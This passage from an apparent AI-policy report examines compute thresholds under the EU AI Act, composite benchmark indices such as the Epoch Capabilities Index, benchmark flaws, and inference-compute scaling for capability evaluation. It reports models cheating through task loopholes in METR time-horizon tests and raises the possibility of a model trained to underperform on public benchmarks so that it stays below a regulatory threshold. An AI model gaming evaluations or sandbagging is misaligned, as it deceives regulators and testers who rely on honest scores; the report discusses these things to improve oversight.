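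Because of this last exclusion, two identical models can differ in legal status. Suppose the developer of the 9 × 10^24 FLOP model also uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP to generate synthetic data that it keeps private and 6 × 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, so the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. If the developer had published the synthetic data, the count would be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption would not apply. Amounts like these are realistic. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training.

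The guidelines also allow a provider's estimate to be off by 30%, so a company that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25. This margin matters little compared with algorithmic progress. At 3x a year, methods improve by 30% in about three months.

The larger problem is that a FLOP in one stage of training can improve a model far more than a FLOP in another, which more careful addition would not fix. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on GPT-4o. The reasoning training likely took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Yet scores rose from 48% to 77% on graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems, partly because o1 also generates more reasoning before answering. Epoch AI believes that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Even if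 the rules count the reasoning training, a 10% increase in total compute doesn't reflect a change of that size. A weighted sum might, but nobody yet knows the weights, and they probably depend on how good the underlying model is.

Regulators also have to take the reported compute figures largely on trust. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to verify them. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. This is a sensible reason to ask questions, but the developer may have found a better method rather than under-reported compute.

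### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

Training compute can be a poor guide to which model is more capable, even among models well inside the regulated range. OpenAI released both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train. Yet on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting scores 2.65, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. The difference of 0.56 is about what the frontier gains in a year. If k is 0.168, OpenAI would have needed roughly 28 times GPT-4.5's training compute to close that gap by scale alone. The values of k estimated from separate Llama families give multiples from 16 to just over 100.

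The comparison is slightly biased against training compute as a predictor, because GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4.5 does not. xAI's Grok 4 is a closer match, since it is also a reasoning model. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and used roughly a fifth as much training compute. By Ho and colleagues' k, Grok 4 should have scored 0.27 points higher than GPT-5, but it scored 2.51, which was 0.14 points lower.

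Methods across the industry can't have improved that much in a month. More likely, some companies have better methods than others at any given time, so the difference belongs in ε rather than β. Lowering the threshold every year would not correct for it.

The EU's threshold still works as a first filter for these models, since all three are above it. But an agency that used training compute to decide which to examine first would have started with the wrong ones. A higher threshold, set between the training compute of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, would have flagged GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

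### Fixed and moving thresholds

Hooker (2024), discussed by Heim and Koessler, questioned whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds written into law could soon become obsolete. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises the AI Act on similar grounds and adds that a FLOP threshold departs from the principle that laws should not favour one technology over another.

Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for harm, and would not use it alone to decide what safeguards a company must adopt. They defend it as an initial filter for identifying which companies must notify the government and test their models. The test results can then determine the safeguards. Better measures exist, but regulators can't obtain them as early. Heim and Koessler also expect efficiency gains to make the threshold less useful only gradually,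 which leaves time to adjust it.

This defence deals well with false alarms, because the tests can show that a flagged model is harmless, with only some wasted effort. It is much weaker on misses, because a model that the filter never flags may never reach the second stage. The Commission's power to designate such a model helps only if somebody notices it first, so the filter's miss rate matters most.

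Whether an agency should move its threshold, and in which direction, depends on what it wants to hold steady.

| Rule for a threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP | Threshold after three years | What stays roughly constant |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by 6 each year | 4.6 × 10^22 | Capability, if methods improve 6x a year |
| Divide by 3 each year | 3.7 × 10^23 | Capability, if methods improve 3x a year |
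| Leave it alone | 10^25 | Physical compute |
| Multiply by 4 each year, in line with the largest training runs | 6.4 × 10^26 | Distance from the largest runs |

Erben and colleagues want the threshold to rise with the frontier. They would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and would raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because the current one now covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. To keep the threshold current, they suggest reviewing it twice a year or setting it by a formula, such as one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold but, as Ansari notes, contains no such formula. A fixed threshold of 10^26 might not stay selective for long, since about 30 models are projected to exceed it by 2027.

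A threshold tied to the frontier suits the AI Act, whose definition of high-impact capabilities also moves with the frontier. Companies have tended to spend their efficiency gains on larger models, so the leaders in capability are usually among the leaders in compute. But one very large, inefficient training run would raise the threshold for everyone, which is a good reason to follow the trend in large runs instead of the single largest. Another weakness is that a developer might not know in advance whether its model will be covered.

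For a law aimed at a fixed danger, such as the mass-casualty harms in California's law, raising the compute threshold to keep up with the largest training runs moves it the wrong way. If those runs grow 4x a year and methods become 3x more efficient, the effective compute available below the threshold grows 12x a year. But dividing the threshold by 3 each year to offset better methods soon becomes impractical. After three years, a threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP would fall to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, the compute used to train a language model in the Commission's guidelines that has only 1.7 billion parameters. No agency could examine every model of that size. A law aimed at a fixed danger will therefore soon need another indicator for smaller models, whether or not its compute threshold changes.

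Hooker and her critics disagree about how many dangerous models fall below the training-compute threshold. To find out, an agency could test a sample of models trained with 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP for dangerous capabilities each year, giving them all the same strong tools and token budgets. If the dangerous ones stay near the top of the range, the threshold is a sound filter. If models trained with 10^24 FLOP can soon do what once took 10^25, a fixed threshold is already missing dangerous models and a rising one will miss more.

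Better estimates of g would also help. Erben and colleagues ask whether enforcement authorities could pay for ablation studies, which train models with and without a given improvement to measure its effect. Running these studies at several scales would show whether the improvement helps small models as much as large ones.

Forecasts are easier to make but can be too wide to distinguish slow progress from fast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the index that Scher used. Scher predicted that, by 29 September 2026, the least training compute used to reach 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Progress of only 3x a year would give about 1.3 × 10^24, which is inside that interval, so the result could be consistent with both the slow view and the fast view. The commenter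 who had criticised Scher's method gave a narrower range, from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24, which would exclude a result of 1.3 × 10^24.

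## Capability scores built from many benchmarks

Test scores ranked GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 correctly, while training compute did not, and they could also flag a small but well-made model that a compute threshold misses. But a single benchmark is a poor legal threshold because it covers few skills and soon becomes too easy. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into one capability score per model.

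*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for doing this under the AI Act. The paper, another of the Joint Research Centre's six studies, describes how a regulator could use a table of test results to decide whether a model matches the most advanced ones.

### The principal-component proposal

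The regulator first chooses benchmarks that are well known, varied, public and cheap to run. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest six: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MATH-level-5 (hard mathematics), HumanEval (short programming problems), and reduced versions of SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) and MLE-bench (building machine-learning systems). The regulator then fills in a table of models and their scores. The study's worked example uses only the first four benchmarks and covers 33 models, all released by early 2025 and since superseded.

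To put the benchmarks on a common scale, the analyst subtracts each one's average and divides by its spread. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of these adjusted scores that varies most from model to model. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this sum, the first principal component, as general capability. In their example it works out as

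score = 3.27G + 2.60U + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

where G, U, M and H are a model's results on GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, each as a fraction between 0 and 1. After allowing for their different spreads, the four benchmarks count almost equally, at 23% to 26% each. A plain average would therefore give nearly the same ranking, and a regulator would find it much easier to explain to a company that objects.

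Finally, the regulator picks a reference model that it considers just inside the class, and that model's score becomes the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an example. It scores 0.99, and nine of the 33 models reach that score. Mistral Large misses it by 0.05, and another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond would have put it over. Different test settings can easily change a result by more than that. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model's results ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. Six points on GPQA-Diamond would move a model's combined score by 0.20, so the proposal needs the exact test procedure it insists on.

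To save money, a provider would run the tests in stages. Testing would stop for a model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro, or below 40% on GPQA-Diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. Only the remaining models would take the expensive tests of software and machine-learning work. This is efficient if abilities rise together, but for a specialist model that does badly on exams, testing would stop before measuring how well it uses a computer.

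Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much the ranking changes when benchmarks are removed. Dropping any one benchmark gave a Kendall's τ of 0.91 to 0.93, so about 96% of pairs of models kept their order. With only two benchmarks left, τ was still 0.80 to 0.88. They call the method robust enough for practical use but describe the analysis as preliminary. The ranking is stable among these 33 models, but they didn't count errors at the threshold or hold out a whole type of model.

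However, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test was broken for this model and present the table only as an illustration. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, by contrast, places DeepSeek-R1 about 9 points above GPT-4o, on a scale where GPT-4o and GPT-5 are about 21 points apart. A regulator that relied on the first table would have missed a model well above its threshold.

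### The Epoch Capabilities Index

That second scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of the capability score that Ho and colleagues used to estimate algorithmic progress. It borrows from item response theory, the branch of statistics that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the core equation, which in slightly different notation is

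expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks in the index, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, are equally difficult but have different slopes. As a model rises from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score goes from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models in that range better, though it says less about models far outside it.

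Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from benchmark scores alone, without using training compute or release dates. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The curve matters most near the top of a benchmark. Under the principal-component formula, a five-point gain on HumanEval raises the capability score by the same amount whether a model goes from 50% to 55% or from 93% to 98%. On the ECI's curve, the second gain implies more than six times as large an increase in capability as the first. That larger estimate makes sense if the last few questions are really hard, but it is misleading if they are faulty.

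### Models with missing scores

No laboratory runs every model on every benchmark. One edition of the ECI used 1,123 scores from 147 models and 39 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

Ordinary principal component analysis needs a complete table, so Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in a small number of missing scores with values predicted from the rest of the table. Some numbers in the completed table are hard to believe. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, gets 73% on MATH-level-5, about the same as OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, despite getting 8% on MMLU-Pro. The 73% must be either a predicted value or the result of a faulty run.

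Epoch AI fits the equation only to the scores that exist, without filling in missing ones, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. This still assumes that the missing scores would have fitted the same pattern as the observed ones. If a model has never taken a hacking test, both methods in effect assume that it hacks about as well as its other results suggest.

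Missing scores can also bias a capability score, depending on why they are missing. Winsteps' *Missing data*, a guide to software for analysing tests, warns that gaps skew a measure when, for example, an examiner records wrong answers as missing. A developer that publishes only its flattering scores creates a similar bias. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. But its coverage of smaller models is less complete because it tests frontier models first, according to a comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Models below the compute thresholds are therefore likely to have the least data, although they are the ones for which a regulator most needs a second indicator.

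### What one number leaves out

In the 33-model example, the first principal component accounts for 69% of the variation in scores and the second, which the proposed score discards, accounts for 18%. Researchers disagree on how many components there are. The *ADELE technical blog* cites studies that found one, two and three underlying abilities, and attributes the disagreement mainly to changing sets of models and narrow sets of benchmarks.

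*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, scores models on four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work (long tasks with tools) and older question-answering tests. Using four abilities predicted withheld benchmark scores much better than using one. However, a more detailed profile needs more benchmark results than anyone has. Only 6% of the model and benchmark pairs had data, and repeated runs settled on the same four abilities only after the researchers added assumptions, including that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. Nobody had run the benchmarks most relevant to the older question-answering ability on any frontier model, so that assumption largely determined how recent models scored on it.

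A single score is most dangerous when it barely reflects the ability that matters. None of the six benchmarks in the EU proposal involves breaking into a computer system. The ECI can have a similar problem. Suppose a company trains an otherwise ordinary model to hack, and it performs like a model with an ECI of 135 on twelve general benchmarks and 155 on two hacking benchmarks. If all fourteen count equally, its ECI is about 138, so an agency that reviews only models scoring at least 150 would miss it. Epoch AI itself warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field.

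The obvious remedy is a separate index for each field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* covers mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The general index contained almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build the cybersecurity index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses that index to place the April version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The index is still incomplete, because most of its tests measure how well a model exploits known software weaknesses, not how well it finds new ones.

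Epoch AI rescales each of these indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can show a jump by one model but not a long-term acceleration in hacking ability relative to everything else. This limits their usefulness for laws aimed at a fixed danger.

### How benchmarks wear out

Benchmarks typically saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Hobbhahn and colleagues concede that HumanEval may have reached this point before the EU proposal appeared. They propose retiring a benchmark once the top three models are within one percentage point of its ceiling, and reviewing the whole set every six months.

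The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be far below 100%. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its 898 software weaknesses allow the kind of attack that counts as success, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score. Without a correction like this, an index built on the ECI's equation treats impossible questions as difficult ones, so a model that has solved every solvable question appears to have room to improve.

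SWE-bench Verified shows how such a ceiling can go unnoticed. It contains 500 repair tasks from real software projects, and a patch passes if it satisfies a set of automated tests. When OpenAI investigated in early 2026, the best score had taken six months to rise from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. This implies a ceiling near 84% for a model that solves every task correctly but can't guess what the flawed tests require. Progress may have slowed because models had few fairly tested tasks left to solve. OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the tasks.

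Epoch AI earlier judged the benchmark's error rate to be relatively low, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Such faults are easy to overlook while models are weak, since a weak model fails the task anyway. They cause a large share of the remaining failures only as models improve, which is when a regulator relies on the benchmark to tell the leading models apart.

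Automated tests can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, paid four maintainers of the software projects to review patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers, whose reviews covered 95 of the 500 tasks, would have rejected many of the patches.

Newer benchmarks need audits too. In 2026, OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes how AI investigators flagged suspicious tasks and five software engineers then reviewed each one, forming their own view before using the AI's analysis. The engineers were more likely than the AI investigators to call a task broken, so an agency that relied on automated audits alone would probably miss some broken tasks.

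Faulty questions can distort a ranking if they affect some models more than others. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. It found that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. In the equation y = αx + β + ε, most of the change was in β, so a regulator could have kept its ranking of models but would have had to change its threshold.

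Leaked questions are more likely to change the order, because they help only the models that trained on them. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* finds that 38% of benchmarks reuse existing tests or exams, which raises the risk that models have memorised answers. Hobbhahn and colleagues want public benchmarks so that companies can test themselves, but public questions are the easiest to leak. They suggest the authority could keep hidden test sets as a check. Hidden questions might also expose a company that trains a model to do badly on the public ones to stay below the threshold.

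### Three estimates for one model

Cheating during a test can affect a score more than any of these faults. A model cheats when it gets credit through a loophole without doing the task as intended. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it estimated this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating runs as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Those two methods give the lowest and highest possible estimates, and a third gave about 71 hours.

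The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the difference due to the scoring rule alone equals about 23 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

A run that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. An agency worried about misses would therefore do better to read 11.3 hours as a lower bound than as a best estimate. The agency also has to apply one rule to every model, since a lenient rule raises the scores of the models that cheat most and can change the ranking. It should report the rate of cheating separately, because a capability score doesn't include it.

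### Replacing old tests without losing the scale

An agency that replaces old benchmarks with new ones needs a way to check whether a score of 140 still represents the same capability. The ECI's predictions depend only on the difference between a model's capability (C) and a benchmark's difficulty (D), so adding 100 to every C and every D changes none of them. If two versions of the index share no models or benchmarks, their scales could therefore be offset by any amount.

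Examiners solve this by keeping some questions, called anchor items, in both versions. Suppose three anchors had difficulties of 120, 130 and 140 on the old scale, and a fresh analysis of the new version gives 20, 30 and 40. Adding 100 to everything in the new version puts it on the old scale. (If the gaps between the anchors had also shrunk or grown, the agency would need a multiplier as well.)

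Anchors can leak too. If models have memorised the third one, its estimated difficulty might be 31 instead of 40. The three shifts are then 100, 100 and 109, which average 103, so every new model looks 3 points more capable than it is. An agency can catch this by checking whether the anchors give similar shifts, and correct it by dropping any that has become suspiciously easy. Keeping the anchors secret also helps.

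Models tested on several benchmarks can also link them, and Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the ECI uses such models to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. Its results from 2023 to 2025 on three mathematics tests show how these comparisons form a chain.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K (school problems) | OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 116.8 | 70% | no score | no score |
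| GPT-4o mini | 126.1 | 91% | 7% | no score |
| o3 (high) | 144.3 | no score | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 149.6 | no score | 91% | 27% |

Among the models Epoch AI lists for these three tests, none has a score on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, so the two can be linked only through the competition problems, and each extra step adds error. The link between GSM8K and the competition problems is weak because GPT-4o mini scores near the top of the first and the bottom of the second, and scores near either extreme are poor measures of capability.

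When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, it ran the new version on a selection of existing models, which provides the overlapping scores needed to link the two versions. Too few overlapping scores can make a link unusable. According to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, but too few scores connect it to the public index to compare the two.

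The EU proposal links old and new benchmarks more simply, since an agency can run its reference model on each new set and read off the new threshold. This works only while the reference model can still answer some of the questions. GPT-4o scored about 0% on FrontierMath, so it could not be used to set a threshold on tests that hard. Bolsinova and Maris describe another method: estimate how the original test-takers would have done on the new exam, then set its pass mark so that about the same share would fail. An agency could do this with the models it classified under the old tests.

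That keeps the standard fixed, as a law aimed at a fixed danger requires. Under the AI Act, Hobbhahn and colleagues would instead raise the threshold as the most advanced models improve, so a model could lose its high-impact status without becoming less capable. The agency would still need linked scores to tell a deliberate rise in the threshold from an accidental change in the scale. Epoch AI refits even the ECI as new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly when its own data haven't changed. A rule with a threshold of 150 would therefore have to specify which edition of the index it uses.

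## Inference-time compute

A capability score applies only to the token budget used in the test, so a test with a small budget may understate what a determined user could get out of a model. With a large enough budget, a model below a training-compute threshold may also perform like one above it.

### How a fixed model gains from more computation

A model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it writes, so it may fail at a problem that takes many steps if it has to answer at once, but succeed if it can write out its reasoning, notice a mistake and start again. With tools, it can also take more turns, running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. A long run eventually exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once, so the surrounding software replaces the earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction.

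A tester can also let the model hand in several answers during one run, or start several separate runs and keep the best. If each run solves a task with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs solves it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten runs. Extra runs don't help if the model never solves the task, and they are useful only if someone can recognise the right answer. An attacker can tell when an attempt to break into a server has worked, but someone with ten different laboratory protocols may have no way to tell which one works. Extra runs therefore probably increase the risk from hacking more than the risk from weapons advice.

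### Success curves over token budgets

The fullest measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three successive releases from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). They used five benchmarks: FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and HealthBench (medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria).

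The researchers added earlier results from two of the Institute's hacking tests. Ten models had tried 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model proves it has solved a security problem by finding a hidden piece of text. Five had tried The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In all, the study covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

In the main experiment, each model ran five times on every task in each of two conditions. In one, the model received feedback on whether its answer was correct, and in the other it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended if another model judged three or more in a row to be equivalent. The limit per run was 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. The hacking tests, which always gave feedback, had limits of 50 million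 and 100 million.

To draw a curve, McFadyen and colleagues record for each run i its final score sᵢ (usually 1 if the model solved the task and 0 if it didn't) and the number of tokens κᵢ it had used when it first reached that score. The run's own curve is

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the curve for the benchmark is the average over all N runs:

S(t) = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ(t)

One set of long runs gives an estimate of the success rate at every smaller token budget. Suppose a model attempts a task four times, succeeding after 200,000, 900,000 and 6 million tokens and failing once. Its success rate is 25% at 200,000 tokens, 50% at 900,000 and 75% at 6 million, so a test with a budget of 1 million tokens would have reported 50%.

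The curve can't show what happens beyond the largest budget, but its slope at that point gives a clue:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The slope g is the gain from the last doubling of the token budget, expressed as percentage points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if g is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. In an invented example, a model scores 37% at 25 million tokens and 40% at 50 million, so g is about 10. An agency with a danger line of 45% would class the model as safe if it recorded only the 40% score, but the model would reach 45% at about 160 million tokens if the slope holds.

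The next table shows the average gains from raising the budget from what other testers usually allow to the cap in this study. The last column shows each gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
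| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench's raw gain was small because its token cap was only about 1.4 times the usual budget. Per tenfold increase in tokens, its scores rose almost as fast as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still gaining more than 1 point per tenfold increase when they reached the cap. HealthBench scores barely rose, gaining 0.3 points from about 600 times as many tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only twelve of its problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two problems. Some of the usual budgets are also estimates, converted from limits on time or turns.

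On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, while the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it had reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the attack.

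Most scores are published without enough information to place them on such a curve. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including system cards, leaderboards and papers, and found no token limit in 42 of them.

### Why one budget understates newer models

Suppose last year's model scores 30% with 1 million tokens and 35% with 10 million, and this year's model scores 35% and 55% with the same budgets. A tester who allows only 1 million tokens would measure 5 points of progress, while a user who uses 10 million would get 20.

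McFadyen and colleagues found this pattern on some benchmarks. They measured how steeply each model's curve rose between its first successes and the point where it flattened or hit the cap, and compared this slope with the model's release date. Kendall's τ was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks and 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, so newer models usually gained more from each extra token on these benchmarks. On the other three benchmarks with several tasks, τ was between −0.07 and 0.20, which is little or no trend.

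To explain the steeper curves, the researchers checked whether newer models solved new tasks, solved the same tasks with fewer tokens, or solved them more consistently. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks that contain several tasks and were more consistent on five, but used fewer tokens on only four. The newly solved tasks also tended to be harder. Harder tasks usually take more tokens, so a small token budget cuts off many of the runs in which a newer model would have solved a task its predecessor couldn't.

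Suppose y = αx + β + ε, where x is a model's score on a small inference budget and y is its score on a large one. If newer models score higher on the small budget and also gain more from the large one, α is above 1. The small-budget test can then still rank models correctly, but a correction fitted to last year's models will underestimate the large-budget scores of this year's. An agency can check for this by fitting the correction without the latest generation and measuring how much it underestimates that generation's scores.

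### Repeated and parallel attempts

Letting models submit more than one answer helped on all five main benchmarks. The gain between the first answer and the best result ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback mattered most on the exam, where repeated answers added 25.2 points when the software told models whether they were right and 9.3 when it didn't. (The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could otherwise have answered by elimination.)

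The study counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, even when the model received no feedback. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user who can't check the answers would get these lower rates.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where any score above the median counted as a success, and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain was only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks, where each run needs many tokens to make progress.

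The benchmark with the flattest curve gained the most from parallel attempts. The curve measured only the effect of longer runs, which didn't help. The comparison also went against the general trend, in which newer models gained less from separate attempts than older ones did. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. An agency testing a new model on difficult technical work should therefore spend its budget on long runs first.

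These results are a conservative estimate of how much extra computation can improve performance, because McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout and did not try more elaborate ways of searching for an answer.

### Flat curves and what causes them

Other experiments found much less benefit from large budgets. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) reports on tests that government bodies from several countries ran together. In the cybersecurity tests, two unnamed models attempted capture-the-flag tasks from two benchmarks, Intercode and the harder Cybench, with limits of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens. The testers worked out the results for smaller budgets from the records of these runs, much as McFadyen and colleagues did. Both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens.

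One of the models used up its whole token budget in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, but doubling the limit made almost no difference. Reaching the limit therefore isn't evidence that the limit caused the failure, and testers have to raise it to find out whether it did.

These results are compatible with curves that still rise at 50 million tokens if the two models, which solved only about 8% and 10% of Cybench, were too weak for the harder tasks. More tokens might also have helped if spent on repeated attempts. On Intercode, the models succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 57% and 49% of tasks, so a user who could try several times would have solved more tasks with either model.

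In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) set budgets in dollars instead of tokens. On Cybench, they compared what each model had solved after spending $0.80 with its full result, usually under a limit of $2.10 per attempt.

| Model | Cybench success at $0.80 | Cybench success at full budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |

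The models rank in the same order at both budgets. But if an agency had set its danger threshold at 70%, a test at $0.80 would have missed Claude Opus 4.8, one of three models that exceed the threshold at the full budget. GPT-5.5 gained little from the larger budget because it was already near the top of the benchmark.

A dollar budget also favours cheap models. At the full budget, DeepSeek v4 Flash used its tools about 145 times per attempt and outperformed Claude Opus 4.8, which used them about 24 times. An agency worried about criminals with limited money may want to compare models at equal dollar budgets, but equal token budgets give more information about the models themselves.

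Kassianik and colleagues also tested defensive work, in which a model answers questions about cyberattacks by searching recorded security logs. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The researchers suggest that the extra money often pays for more searches after the model has missed the crucial evidence.

This is weak evidence that larger budgets help attackers more than defenders. GPT-5.5 gained 6.9 points on the defensive questions when it could spend more than $0.80. The questions are also old and public, and GPT-5.5 scored about 55% on them without seeing any logs. Answers that a model remembers take few tokens, which may have flattened the curves.

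Refusals can keep a model's score flat as its compute budget grows. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 of its Cybench attempts before using a tool, so it would have scored zero at any budget. The flat result on SWE-Bench Pro does not hold for all programming tasks. McFadyen and colleagues list MirrorCode, a test of very long coding tasks by Epoch AI and METR, among the cases where other researchers found strong gains from extra computation.

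Before an agency treats a plateau as a model's limit, it should check whether the model was refusing, whether fresh attempts succeed where long ones failed, and whether a stronger model keeps improving on the same tasks.

### Does this defeat training-compute thresholds?

Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that extra inference compute could make a model more capable than its training compute suggests. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times more inference compute. A company could hardly afford this for every customer, but a malicious user might need it for only a handful of tasks.

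How far this works depends on the exchange rate between the two kinds of compute. Ord relies on an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI from 2023, before the first reasoning models. They found that 10 times more inference compute could improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute. As a formula, this is roughly

equivalent training compute = C × m^r

where C is the model's actual training compute, m is the multiple of inference compute, and r is between about 0.5 and 1. Ord's example corresponds to an r of 0.75.

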